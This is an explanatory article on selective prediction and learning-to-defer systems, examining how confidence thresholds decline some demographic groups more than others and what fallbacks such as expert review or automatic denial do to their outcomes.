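# Unequal abstention: who is declined by selective prediction and learning-to-defer systems, and what happens to them

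## What happens when a model declines to decide

In selective prediction, a machine learning model makes predictions only for cases where its confidence is high enough. It abstains on the rest, meaning that it gives no prediction, and these are called declined cases. Selective prediction is also known as selective classification or classification with a reject option. The idea goes back to work in the 1950s on machines that read printed characters. It suits settings where mistakes have serious consequences and something else can take over, such as medical diagnosis, where an uncertain scan can go to a doctor.

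*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field and describes three benefits of letting a model decline. Accuracy rises on the cases it answers, users may trust the system more, and people need to review only a small share of the work. These are average benefits. A model does not decline cases at random, and the people it declines may come disproportionately from one ethnic group, sex, nationality or age band. Their cases then go through a different process, which may be better, slower, or simply a refusal. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that abstention can even widen the accuracy gap between groups while average accuracy rises.

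### Confidence, threshold and coverage

A classifier usually computes a probability for each possible answer and returns the most likely one. The simplest confidence score is that answer's probability, or some function of it. For questions with two answers, Jones and colleagues use ½ log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the predicted answer. The score is zero at p = 0.5, when both answers have the same probability, and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

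Language models allow other scores. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) ask a model the same question several times and count how many answers agree. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the percentage that an AI agent states in its own report. A wrong answer can still have a high score of any of these kinds.

The operator then chooses a threshold, and the model abstains whenever the score falls below it. Coverage is the share of all cases that the model answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. A model that answers 800 of 1,000 X-rays and gets 760 of them right has 80% coverage and 95% selective accuracy. Neither number means much without the other, since a model can reach very high selective accuracy by answering almost no cases.

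Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually raises selective accuracy. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves the exact condition under which selective accuracy does not fall. Moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8, for example, removes the cases that score between those values, so the model must be right on those cases no more often than on the ones that remain. If a band of high scores contains more errors than the band just below it, a stricter threshold discards correct answers and keeps wrong ones. The condition can hold for a whole population and fail for a group within it, because the average is a poor guide to accuracy in a small group.

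Hendrickx and colleagues separate two reasons why a model's confidence might be low. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the relation between the inputs and the answer, perhaps because a relevant feature is missing or the model is too simple. More data of the same kind will not necessarily help. In novelty rejection, the case is unlike anything in the training data. Either could affect some groups more than others, since a form may omit the facts that would settle one group's cases, or the training set may contain few members of that group. The two problems have different remedies, and the abstention rate alone does not show which one a system has.

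### Chow's rule

The classic answer to where the threshold should sit comes from Chow (1957), who treated character recognition as statistical inference and assigned weights to correct readings, misreadings and rejections. The best system is the one with the lowest expected loss under those weights. Chow returned to the subject in 1970, and in the same year Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, stated the rule that a system should reject a case when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on the relative weights of error and rejection.

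Suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a loss of c. If the most likely answer has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. The model should therefore abstain exactly when 1 − p exceeds c, or equivalently, when p is below 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a two-way question with c = 0.2. The model answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and abstains in between. A probability of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%. For a two-way question, c has to be lower than 0.5, because a coin toss has an expected loss of 0.5 and guessing would otherwise be better than abstaining.

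The rule also links a group's abstention rate to its error rate. If the threshold is t, every declined case has at least a 1 − t chance of error, so a model can decline many cases only if it would make many errors at full coverage, that is, with no abstention. Hellman and Raviv use this to show that the share of declined cases is at most the full-coverage error rate divided by 1 − t. With a threshold of 80%, a model that would err on 4% of one group's cases can decline at most 20% of them. If it would err on 12% of another group's cases, it can decline at most 60% of those. The actual rates may be much lower, but the group with the higher error rate can lose more coverage.

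This all assumes that p is the true probability. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the scores are estimated from data, as they nearly always are in practice. They add that a single threshold assumes the scores are equally reliable for all kinds of case. The property to check for groups is calibration within each group, which means that among members given a probability of 70%, the outcome occurs 70% of the time, and likewise for other values. If a score of 80% means a true probability of 80% for men but 65% for women, a threshold of 80% lets through answers about women that are less likely to be correct than the operator requires.

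Even a perfectly calibrated model will decline to decide more often for one group if a larger share of that group's cases are close calls on the information available.

The fixed cost c is the other weak point. The literature typically treats it as a constant, as Hendrickx and colleagues note, even though it may vary in reality. Its value also depends on whose losses are counted. An operator who sets c by the price of an hour of a caseworker's time leaves out the harm to the applicant of a month without a decision, which could easily be greater.

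Learning to defer drops the constant penalty for rejecting a case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model to choose between answering and passing the case to a particular decision-maker, given how good that decision-maker is. They give the example of a model that is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma. Ordinary rejection would send those patients to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting that form, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Chow-style rejection is the special case in which the decision-maker has the same loss on every example. Later work covers several experts. In one set of experiments in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), the penalty for passing a case to an expert is 1 if that expert gets it wrong and 0 otherwise.

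### Three inequalities that are easy to confuse

Group coverage is the share of a group's cases that the model answers, and coverage is unequal when this share is larger for one group than for another. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) summarises the differences as a coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus the coverage of the group answered least often. The gap depends on group sizes. If group A has a coverage of 90%, group B has 60% and the groups are equally large, overall coverage is 75% and the gap is 15 points. If B is only a tenth of the population, overall coverage is 87% and the gap is 27 points, although the model still answers 60% of B's cases.

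Unequal selective accuracy concerns only the cases that the model answers, and it can occur even when coverage is equal. For example, a model could answer 80% of the cases in both groups and be right on 97% of them in one and 88% in the other. High selective accuracy also does not show that a group is well served. A model that answers 10 of a group's 100 cases and gets all 10 right has a selective accuracy of 100%, but it leaves 90 people without an answer. Sahoo and colleagues report the coverage gap partly to detect this problem, and they give no error rate for a group with fewer than 25 answered images. Jones and colleagues use "worst group" to mean the group on which the model is least accurate at full coverage, which need not be the group with the lowest coverage.

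Unequal final outcomes are differences in what happens to people once every case has been decided. The fallback is whatever handles the cases the model declines, and system accuracy is accuracy over all cases, whether the model or the fallback decided them. System accuracy is the measure closest to what people experience, and the hardest to obtain. Measuring coverage requires only a log of which cases the model answered and each person's group, while measuring accuracy requires the correct answers, which may never be known. In the set-up that Saketos and colleagues study, the correct answer is revealed only for queries that go to an expert, so errors among the model's accepted answers go undetected. If a system instead rejects every applicant whose case the model declines, errors among those rejections go undetected, because nobody looks at the cases again.

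### The same abstention rates with different fallbacks

For any group, the three quantities fit together in one formula:

system accuracy = coverage × selective accuracy + (1 − coverage) × fallback accuracy

Chatrath and colleagues use it to judge whether a business can rely on an AI agent when people review some of its work. It applies equally well to one group at a time.

In a hypothetical benefit scheme, a model decides whether applicants are eligible. Its coverage is 90% in group A and 60% in group B, and its selective accuracy is 95% in A and 90% in B. The model therefore correctly decides 85.5% of all A's cases (0.90 × 0.95) and 54% of all B's (0.60 × 0.90). The fallback handles the cases the model declines, which are 10% of A's and 40% of B's.

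A perfect expert decides every declined case correctly, which brings the share of correct decisions to 95.5% for A and 94% for B. An expert who is right 85% of the time adds 8.5 points to A and 34 to B. Suppose instead that the scheme automatically denies every declined application, and that 70% of the declined people in each group were eligible. Denial is then correct for only 30% of them, so it adds 3 points to A and 12 to B.

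As a baseline, suppose the model would be right on 75% of the cases it now declines if it had to answer them.

| What happens to declined cases | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert | 95.5% | 94% | 1.5 points |
| Expert who is right 85% of the time | 94% | 88% | 6 points |
| No abstention: the model answers them, 75% correctly | 93% | 84% | 9 points |
| Automatic denial, 70% of the declined eligible | 88.5% | 66% | 22.5 points |

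The abstention rates are the same in the rows with an expert and the row with automatic denial. With either expert, B gains more from abstention than A, and the gap shrinks from the 9 points it would be without abstention. Automatic denial leaves both groups worse off than if the model had guessed, with B losing 18 points and A losing 4.5. Per 1,000 applicants, it turns away 70 eligible people in A and 280 in B.

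If the fallback is equally accurate for both groups, the gap in the table is 31.5 points minus 30 times the fallback's accuracy (as a fraction), where 30 is the difference in coverage. Each 10-point drop in the fallback's accuracy therefore widens the gap by 3 points. Approving every declined applicant by default, which would be right for 70% of them, gives a gap of 10.5 points, less than half the gap under default denial. Even a perfect fallback leaves a gap of 1.5 points, so no fallback that is equally accurate for both groups can bring B level with A.

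The fallback may be more accurate for one group than the other. If the expert is right on 85% of A's declined cases but only 70% of B's, B's overall accuracy falls to 82% and the gap between the groups doubles from 6 percentage points to 12.

The formula uses the fallback's accuracy on the declined cases, and an expert's overall accuracy may be a poor estimate of that. Chatrath and colleagues point out that the cases a threshold sends to people may be systematically harder, so the success rate of human review can change when the threshold does. Their experiment, which covers 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records, assumes that review succeeds 90% of the time rather than measuring it. No system's selective accuracy reached 90% at any coverage they observed, so under this assumption no threshold could raise the combined system's accuracy above 90%.

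The same experiment shows that full-coverage accuracy is a poor guide to how many cases a system will decline. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. For the model and human review together to qualify for a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to people, while Claude Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6% because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Similarly, a single model could be almost equally accurate for two groups at full coverage and still decline one of them far more often.

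### Waiting

Accuracy does not measure how long people wait for a decision. Suppose the model answers immediately and the manual process takes 30 days. If the model declines to decide 10% of cases in group A and 40% in group B, the average wait is 3 days in A and 12 days in B, even if the manual process never makes a mistake. These averages are slightly misleading, because 60% of people in B hear immediately and the other 40% wait the full 30 days, which could affect a job offer or a rent payment.

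The 30 days can also vary. Saketos and colleagues model a system in which a language model can defer queries to experts with limited capacity, and each deferred query joins a queue. The best policy defers a query only when the expected cost of an error by the language model exceeds the cost of the expert's work plus the expected later cost of a longer queue. An answer with the same confidence can therefore go to an expert on a quiet day and straight to the user on a busy one. When the queue is full, the system cannot defer any queries.

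In the invented scheme, congestion lengthens each group's average wait in proportion to its abstention rate. If A and B are equally large, four out of every five cases in the queue belong to B. A backlog that lengthens the process from 30 to 60 days adds 3 days to the average wait in A and 12 days in B.

### Where a declined case goes

Much of the technical literature treats the fallback as an expert. Madras and colleagues assume that this person has information the model lacks, which is the best argument for deferring, though they allow that the person may also be biased or inconsistent. The fallback can also be a slower manual process in which staff apply the same rules by hand, perhaps with the same documents. This process may well be more accurate than the model, but anyone using the formula has to measure that rather than assume it.

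When a model asks for more evidence, somebody else has to supply it. In a public service that will often be the applicant, and the accuracy of the fallback is then limited by the applicant's ability to find the right papers in time. In technical papers that consider the idea, an expert usually supplies the information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a reason to prefer asking the expert for information to handing over the whole case. Software might have access to a patient's vital signs while only a clinician can take an oral history. In some situations neither source alone supports better than 50% accuracy, so no policy for splitting cases between software and clinician can beat 50%, but a model that asks for the history and combines it with the vital signs can.

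Another fallback is a default outcome, which needs no further work from anyone. Denial is the harshest. Doku, who studies ranking systems such as recommenders and clinical triage queues, describes milder ones: showing the most popular items instead, or withholding the automated intervention and leaving the existing order alone. A default does little harm when the decision is about a film recommendation. Fallbacks can also follow one another, as when an applicant does not reply to a request for evidence and the case ends in a default denial. Any measure of the request's accuracy would have to include that applicant.

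Deployed systems do not always label their abstentions, and at least three different events can look like an abstention. In the textbook case, an explicit "I don't know", the model produces a score below the threshold and the output marks the case as unanswered. An auditor with access to the scores can lower the threshold and see which people would then receive a prediction.

A failed match against records may not involve a confidence score at all. Software looks for a person's name, date of birth or reference number in a database and finds either nothing or an entry that disagrees. The failure reflects the state of the database and the strictness of the matching as much as anything about the person. A changed surname or a different spelling of a foreign name can be enough to cause it. Coverage here is the share of people whom the check confirms. Raising it may take better records or looser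 matching, because retraining a model cannot add a missing entry.

Low confidence is only one possible reason for referring a case to manual review. A rule might send staff every application above a certain sum, or a random sample for audit. A high referral rate for one group is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the model had low confidence in its predictions for that group. Some automated checks can approve or refer applications but cannot refuse them. The only errors such a check can make in the cases it decides are wrongful approvals, so its selective accuracy may be excellent for every group, and any wrongful refusals happen during manual review.

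## Five datasets where abstention helped the best-served groups most

Jones and colleagues (ICLR 2021) tested selective prediction on five public datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. They trained an ordinary classifier on each dataset, gradually raised the confidence threshold, and measured each group's accuracy on the cases the classifier still answered. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but most of the gain went to groups that already had high accuracy. The group with the lowest accuracy gained little on most of the datasets and lost accuracy on one.

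### The datasets and their groups

All five datasets contain a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds for most of the training examples but does not determine the right answer. Waterbirds is the simplest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network can classify most of the training images correctly by using the background, but it then tends to fail on birds whose background doesn't match their type.

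| Dataset | What the model predicts | Correlated attribute | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | Blond hair or not | Sex | ResNet-50 |
| Waterbirds (photographs of birds) | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | ResNet-50 |
| CheXpert-device (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lungs | A support device in the image | DenseNet-121 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | BERT |
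| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | Whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words such as "never" | BERT |

ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are neural networks for images, and BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. The X-ray dataset is the closest to a real decision about a person. A chest drain is a treatment for fluid around the lungs, so a network that relies on such devices may detect the fluid in patients whom doctors have already treated and miss it in undiagnosed patients.

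Jones and colleagues defined a group for each combination of label and attribute. CelebA therefore has four groups, including blond men, and MultiNLI, with three labels, has six. The groups that break the correlation between label and attribute are often tiny. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs in CelebA. In MultiNLI, 1,521 of 206,175 training examples are entailments with a negation word. The classifiers never received the group as an input, and the same threshold applied to all examples.

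The main confidence score was the ½ log(p / (1 − p)) described earlier. The team repeated the experiments with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same network many times with random parts switched off and uses disagreement between the runs as a measure of uncertainty. The results were similar, so the problem does not seem specific to one confidence score.

### What happened to the worst group

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell as the confidence threshold rose, because within that group the model's most confident answers were the most likely to be wrong. If a network has learned to treat being male as evidence against being blond, the blond men whose sex is most obvious in the photograph could easily be the ones it misclassifies with the highest confidence. An operator who raised the threshold to prevent mistakes would have made the remaining answers about this group less accurate, even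 as average accuracy improved.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments rose over some ranges of coverage and fell over others, and the rises were mostly small. Larger changes appeared at very low coverage, where the model answers so few cases that a handful of predictions can shift the estimate.

MultiNLI was the only dataset on which the worst group's accuracy improved steadily as coverage fell. Reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. Abstention cut the worst group's error rate by less than a third and the next worst group's by more than three quarters.

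These were small models by today's standards, but Sahoo and colleagues found the CelebA pattern in some newer vision-language models too. In one of them, worst-group error on Waterbirds rose from 73.0% to 78.6% as target coverage fell from 90% to 70%.

### Group-blind abstention as a yardstick

Judging whether a gain of 10 points for one group and 18 for another is unfair requires a baseline. Groups with different error rates have different room for improvement, so their gains would differ somewhat under almost any rule. Jones and colleagues therefore asked how each group would do if abstention ignored group membership.

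Their group-agnostic reference is an imaginary classifier built from a real one. At a given threshold, suppose the real classifier keeps a share r of all the answers it would get right at full coverage, and a share w of all the ones it would get wrong. The reference keeps exactly the same numbers of right and wrong answers, but picks them at random from the whole population. A group whose full-coverage accuracy is A then has

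reference accuracy = A·r / (A·r + (1 − A)·w)

The reference is constructed to have the same average accuracy and overall coverage as the real classifier, so the two can differ only in how these are divided between groups. At a given threshold, the reference's chance of keeping a prediction depends on whether the prediction is correct, but not on which group the person belongs to.

The paper also uses a more generous comparison, the "Robin Hood" reference. It again has the same totals of right and wrong answers, but it keeps right answers from the worst group first and wrong answers from the best group first, so worst-group accuracy rises until it matches the other groups'. Neither reference can be run on new cases, because both require the correct answers in advance. A selective classifier that favoured the worst group would have a worst-group accuracy between those of the two references.

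The real classifiers had lower worst-group accuracy than the group-agnostic reference, often by a wide margin, even on MultiNLI, where the worst group was improving. So the thresholds separated right answers from wrong ones less well for the worst group than for everyone else, in addition to passing on the inequality that already existed at full coverage.

The group-agnostic reference is a modest standard because it equalises neither accuracy nor coverage across groups. Coverage differs because the threshold should remove more cases from a group with more errors.

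### Margins

Jones and colleagues explain the curves using the margin, which is the model's confidence score for a case if its answer is right and the negative of that score if its answer is wrong. Large positive margins are confident correct answers, large negative margins are confident mistakes, and margins near zero are low-confidence answers.

With a threshold of τ, the model gives a correct answer when the margin M is at least τ, gives a wrong answer when M is −τ or lower, and abstains in between. For any group,

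coverage = P(M ≥ τ) + P(M ≤ −τ)

selective accuracy = P(M ≥ τ) / [P(M ≥ τ) + P(M ≤ −τ)]

Raising the threshold removes a wider band from the middle of the group's margin distribution. Accuracy then depends on how much of the distribution is left in each tail.

Proposition 1 in the paper covers margin distributions that are symmetric about their mean. A distribution is left-log-concave if log F is concave everywhere to the left of the mean, where F(x) is the share of margins at or below x. This roughly requires the left tail to thin out at least as fast as an exponential curve. Normal distributions have this property. If a symmetric distribution is left-log-concave, raising the threshold never lowers selective accuracy when full-coverage accuracy is at least 50%, and never raises it when full-coverage accuracy is below 50%. Conversely, if selective accuracy behaves this way however far the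 distribution is shifted left or right, the distribution must be left-log-concave.

The normal case shows why 50% is the dividing line. If margins are normal with mean μ and standard deviation 1, an answer with confidence τ is correct with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−2μτ))

When μ is positive, this probability grows with confidence, so a stricter threshold discards the less reliable answers first. When μ is negative, the probability falls as confidence rises, and a stricter threshold discards the more reliable answers first.

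This fits the two clearest results. Ordinary models that Sagawa and colleagues trained on the same datasets were right on 47.8% of the worst group in CelebA and 66.4% of the worst group in MultiNLI. The first figure is below 50%, consistent with CelebA's falling curve, and the second is above 50%, consistent with MultiNLI's rising curve.

It fits Waterbirds less well. Worst-group accuracy there was 63.7%, yet the curve rose and then fell, which no symmetric left-log-concave distribution can produce. The margins must have had some other distribution, possibly one with fat tails. If a group contains some very confident mistakes, raising the threshold at first removes low-confidence predictions and improves accuracy, but eventually the confident mistakes make up a growing share of the predictions that remain.

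### An example with two groups

Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed margins, each with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0.5 in the weaker group and 1.5 in the stronger one. The operator sets the threshold at 1, which corresponds to a stated probability of about 88%.

At full coverage, an answer is right whenever its margin is positive, so accuracy is 69.1% for the weaker group and 93.3% for the stronger. With the threshold in place, the weaker group gets right answers in 30.9% of cases (a margin of at least 1) and wrong answers in 6.7% (a margin of −1 or lower), so its selective accuracy is 30.9 / (30.9 + 6.7), or 82.2%. For the stronger group, the shares are 69.1% and 0.6%, so selective accuracy is 99.1%.

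With all groups combined, the threshold keeps 61.6% of the right answers and 19.5% of the wrong ones. Using these shares in the formula for the group-agnostic reference gives 87.6% and 97.8%.

| | Weaker group | Stronger group | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 69.1% | 93.3% | 24 points |
| Threshold of 1 | 82.2% | 99.1% | 17 points |
| Group-agnostic reference | 87.6% | 97.8% | 10 points |
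| Robin Hood reference | 93.2% | 93.2% | None |

The last three rows have the same overall coverage (53.7%) and the same overall accuracy (93.2%).

Between the first two rows, abstention cut the gap in error rates by 7 points, but the weaker group's error rate rose from 4.6 times the stronger group's to 20 times. Inequality therefore fell by one measure and rose by the other, which is a good reason for having the reference. In the reference, the same total number of right and wrong answers is distributed without regard to group, and the weaker group's error rate is 12.4% instead of 17.8%.

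The model also answers a smaller share of the weaker group's cases, 37.5% compared with 69.8% for the stronger group. Under the reference, the figures would be 48.6% and 58.7%.

If the weaker group's mean is moved to −0.2, its full-coverage accuracy is 42.1%. At a threshold of 1, the model is confidently right about 11.5% of the group's members and confidently wrong about 21.2%. It declines the remaining two thirds, and selective accuracy drops to 35.2%.

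### Why the weaker group falls short

Proposition 3 gives a condition that the worst group has to meet if it is to do at least as well as the group-agnostic reference at every threshold. It applies when the worst group's full-coverage accuracy is above 50% and the other groups, pooled together, have a higher accuracy that is still short of 100%. Let f(0) be the density of a group's margins at zero, in other words how common close calls are, and let A(0) be its accuracy at full coverage. The condition is

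f_others(0) / f_worst(0) ≤ (1 − A_others(0)) / (1 − A_worst(0))

This condition is equivalent to the worst group having at least as many close calls per error as the other groups. A threshold just above zero removes only close calls, so it can help a group only to the extent that the group's errors are close calls. In the example with means of 0.5 and 1.5, the density at zero divided by the error rate is 1.14 for the weaker group and 1.94 for the stronger one, so the condition fails. The model makes few mistakes on the stronger group, and most of them are low-confidence, while a larger share of its mistakes on the weaker group are high-confidence and cannot be caught by a low threshold.

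The condition concerns only thresholds near zero, so meeting it does not guarantee a good result. Proposition 4 covers every threshold but makes a stronger assumption, that the two margin distributions have the same shape, with one shifted to the left of the other, and that the logarithm of the density is concave, as it is for a normal distribution. Under that assumption, the worst group cannot beat the group-agnostic reference.

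The weaker group's correct answers lie closer to zero than the stronger group's, so the threshold removes a larger share of them. Its wrong answers extend further from zero, so the threshold removes a smaller share of those. In the example, the threshold keeps 45% of the weaker group's correct answers and 22% of its wrong ones, compared with 74% and 9% for the stronger group. The reference applies the pooled shares to both groups, so it must treat the weaker group better, keeping more of its correct answers and fewer of its wrong ones.

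The mixed curves show that real margin distributions are not copies of each other, so the propositions explain a tendency but do not predict the result on any particular dataset. Still, assuming that the distributions are copies is a natural starting point when one group is simply harder for the model to classify. Under that assumption, a single threshold always disadvantages the harder group, even if the threshold is chosen without bias.

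### Training on the worst group's loss

If low accuracy at full coverage is the source of the trouble, an obvious remedy is to repair it before introducing a threshold. Jones and colleagues did this with group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, where the loss is a penalty for poor predictions. A group with 56 members out of 4,795 hardly affects that average. Group DRO minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

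minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

Sagawa and colleagues' version of the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. It raises a group's weight when its loss is high, and scales each model update by the weight of the example's group. This differs from giving small groups more weight, because some small groups are easy and some large ones are hard.

Changing the objective may have no effect on its own. A large network can fit its training examples perfectly, so that every group's training loss, including the largest, is close to zero. With the usual settings on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1% from both ordinary training and group DRO. They had to stop the network from fitting perfectly, either by ending training early or by penalising large weights much more heavily than usual. After a wider search over such settings for both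 methods, their results at full coverage were as follows.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Jones and colleagues trained models with group DRO, which raised accuracy in the worst groups by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. When they applied selective classification to these models, abstention improved accuracy in every group, which it had not done with the ordinary models. This change came from retraining the classifier, without a new rule for abstaining.

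The drawback is that somebody has to label the group of every training example, and the developer has to know which groups matter before training starts. The finished model does not need group labels for new cases. Labelling bird backgrounds is easy, but labelling ethnicity or disability may mean asking people for information that an organisation has never collected.

Newer methods need fewer group labels. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, use them only in a small validation set, which they compare with the training data to decide how much weight to give each training example. Their method reaches a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, against 90.6% and 89.3% for group DRO. Some methods, such as neural classification trees, use no group labels. This method separates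 the examples that a model gets wrong during training from the ones it gets right and trains specialised parts of the network on each. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, report that it reaches 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, a few points behind group DRO. All these figures are for full coverage. The theory gives some reason to expect that abstention would then help every group, as it did after group DRO, but this is still a guess.

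Wrong labels are a bigger problem for group DRO than missing ones. When Jo and colleagues flipped a random 10% of the training labels on Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy dropped from 90.6% to 72.9%. With 30% flipped, it was 52.2%. A mislabelled example has a high loss however good the model is, so a method that prioritises high losses ends up prioritising mislabelled examples. This matters for any organisation that trains on its own past decisions, some of which were presumably wrong.

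Other work addresses the abstention rule itself. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* proves that a condition called sufficiency can ensure that abstention improves performance for all groups.

### Groups that depend on the answer

Of the five datasets, only CelebA groups people by a demographic attribute. CivilComments groups comments by what they mention, not who wrote them, and the other three datasets use image backgrounds, medical devices and the word "never". The correlations between these attributes and the labels are also unusually strong, in some cases because researchers built them in. The experiments show that abstention can magnify disparities and how it does so, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens in public services or banks.

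Even in CelebA, the worst group is blond men, not men as a whole. Blondness is the label the model has to predict, so nobody can tell whether a person belongs to this group when the model decides. The equivalent in a benefit scheme would be eligible applicants of a particular nationality. An audit by sex alone would probably have missed the problem, because only about one in fifty of the men in the CelebA training set is blond. A model that was right about 48% of the blond men and 99% of the other men would be right about 98% of men. Auditors of real systems usually know a person's nationality or age but not the correct decision, so they can easily produce the reassuring figure for a whole nationality or age group but can't calculate the figure for its eligible members.

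Jones and colleagues studied only selective accuracy, leaving to future work the downsides of abstaining and the question of whether unequal coverage is itself unfair. Their remedy does not settle either issue, because groups with equal accuracy at full coverage can still differ in both coverage and accuracy once there is a threshold. Suppose the margins are normally distributed in two groups, with mean and standard deviation both 0.5 in the first and both 1.5 in the second. If the model answers everyone, it is right about 84.1% of each group. At a threshold of 1, it answers 16% of the first group with 99.2% accuracy, and 68% of the second with 93.0% accuracy.

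The first group has higher selective accuracy. It also has higher system accuracy, 95.7% against 93.6%, if a caseworker who is right 95% of the time decides the declined cases. If the declined cases are instead automatically denied, which is the right decision 30% of the time, system accuracy is 41% for the first group and 73% for the second.

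## How the choice of confidence score changes who is declined

An operator can change which cases a model declines by replacing its confidence score, without retraining the model or altering its answers. Sahoo and colleagues showed this with three vision-language models, which classify a photograph by comparing it with short text descriptions. They kept each model's answers fixed, replaced one confidence score with another, and measured which groups of images the model declined. The replacement removed most of the coverage gap on one dataset and raised error there by about two points, but on the other dataset it narrowed the gap much less and raised error by about four points.

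### Two scores from the same logits

The models are OpenAI's CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on the public dataset LAION-2B, and Google's SigLIP. All three are frozen, meaning that the researchers did not train them further. Each model turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and does the same for a description of each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird". It then calculates a logit for each class, which measures how similar the description's list is to the photograph's, and outputs the class with the highest logit.

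The margin is the highest logit minus the second highest. Unlike Jones and colleagues' margin, it does not depend on whether the answer is right. When a question has only two possible answers, the margin normally ranks cases in the same order as Jones and colleagues' confidence score.

The maximum logit score uses only the highest logit, while the margin is the difference between the two highest. Suppose the two highest logits are 30 and 24 for one photograph, and 33 and 31 for another. A system that uses the margin declines the second photograph first, because its margin is 2 and the first photograph's is 6. A system that uses the maximum logit declines the first photograph first, because 30 is lower than 33.

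The two scores are related:

maximum logit = average of the two highest logits + half the margin

The average reflects how well the picture matches the descriptions at all, and the margin reflects how far the winner is ahead.

The margin is a natural confidence score because a small gap between two classes' logits often means a mistake. But when a waterbird is standing on land, the background may raise the "landbird" logit and shrink the margin even if the model is right. Sahoo and colleagues tested this by pasting the same birds, at the same size and position, onto new backgrounds. Switching between land and water changed the margin 1.67 times as much as switching to another background of the same type for OpenAI's model, 1.56 times for LAION's and 1.39 times for SigLIP. For the average of the two logits, the ratio was at most 1.09. Background type therefore seems to affect confidence mainly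 through the margin, although pasted images may not behave quite like real photographs.

### Equal coverage at every threshold

Sahoo and colleagues prove that the coverage gap is zero at every threshold if and only if the score has the same distribution in every group.

Overall coverage is the average of the group coverages, weighted by group size. It equals the lowest group coverage, giving a gap of zero, only when every group has the same coverage. If the gap is zero at every threshold, the same share of each group scores above every threshold, so the groups have identical score distributions. Conversely, if the distributions are identical, every threshold accepts the same share of each group.

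A score that depends on the group can still give equal coverage at one threshold. An audit at that threshold would find no gap in coverage, but one could open as soon as the operator changed the threshold.

Independence is also hard to reconcile with calibration. If a score is a calibrated probability of being right within each group, each group's average score equals its accuracy at full coverage. Two groups with accuracies of 95% and 85% then have different average scores, so their coverage must differ at some thresholds. Unless the model is equally accurate for both groups, the operator has to give up either calibration within groups or equal coverage at every threshold.

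### How a group's ranking determines its average deficit

The size of the shortfall depends on where the score ranks a group's members. Pick one member of the group and one case from outside it at random, and let A be the probability that the member has the higher score, counting a tie as half. This is the group's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A value of 0.5 means that neither side tends to score higher, and a lower value means that the group tends to lose coverage first. If the group makes up a share π of all cases, then

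average coverage deficit = (1 − π) × (½ − A)

The deficit is overall coverage minus the group's coverage, and the average covers every level of overall coverage from 0% to 100%.

Lowering the threshold from the top traces a curve of the group's coverage against everyone else's, and the area under this curve is A. If the two coverages were always equal, the curve would be a diagonal line with an area of ½, so ½ − A is the group's average lag behind everyone else. Overall coverage includes the group itself, so the group's average lag behind the overall figure is only (1 − π)(½ − A). For example, if a group makes up 20% of cases (π = 0.2) and its members outscore non-members 35% of the time (A = 0.35), its average lag behind overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.15, or 12 percentage points.

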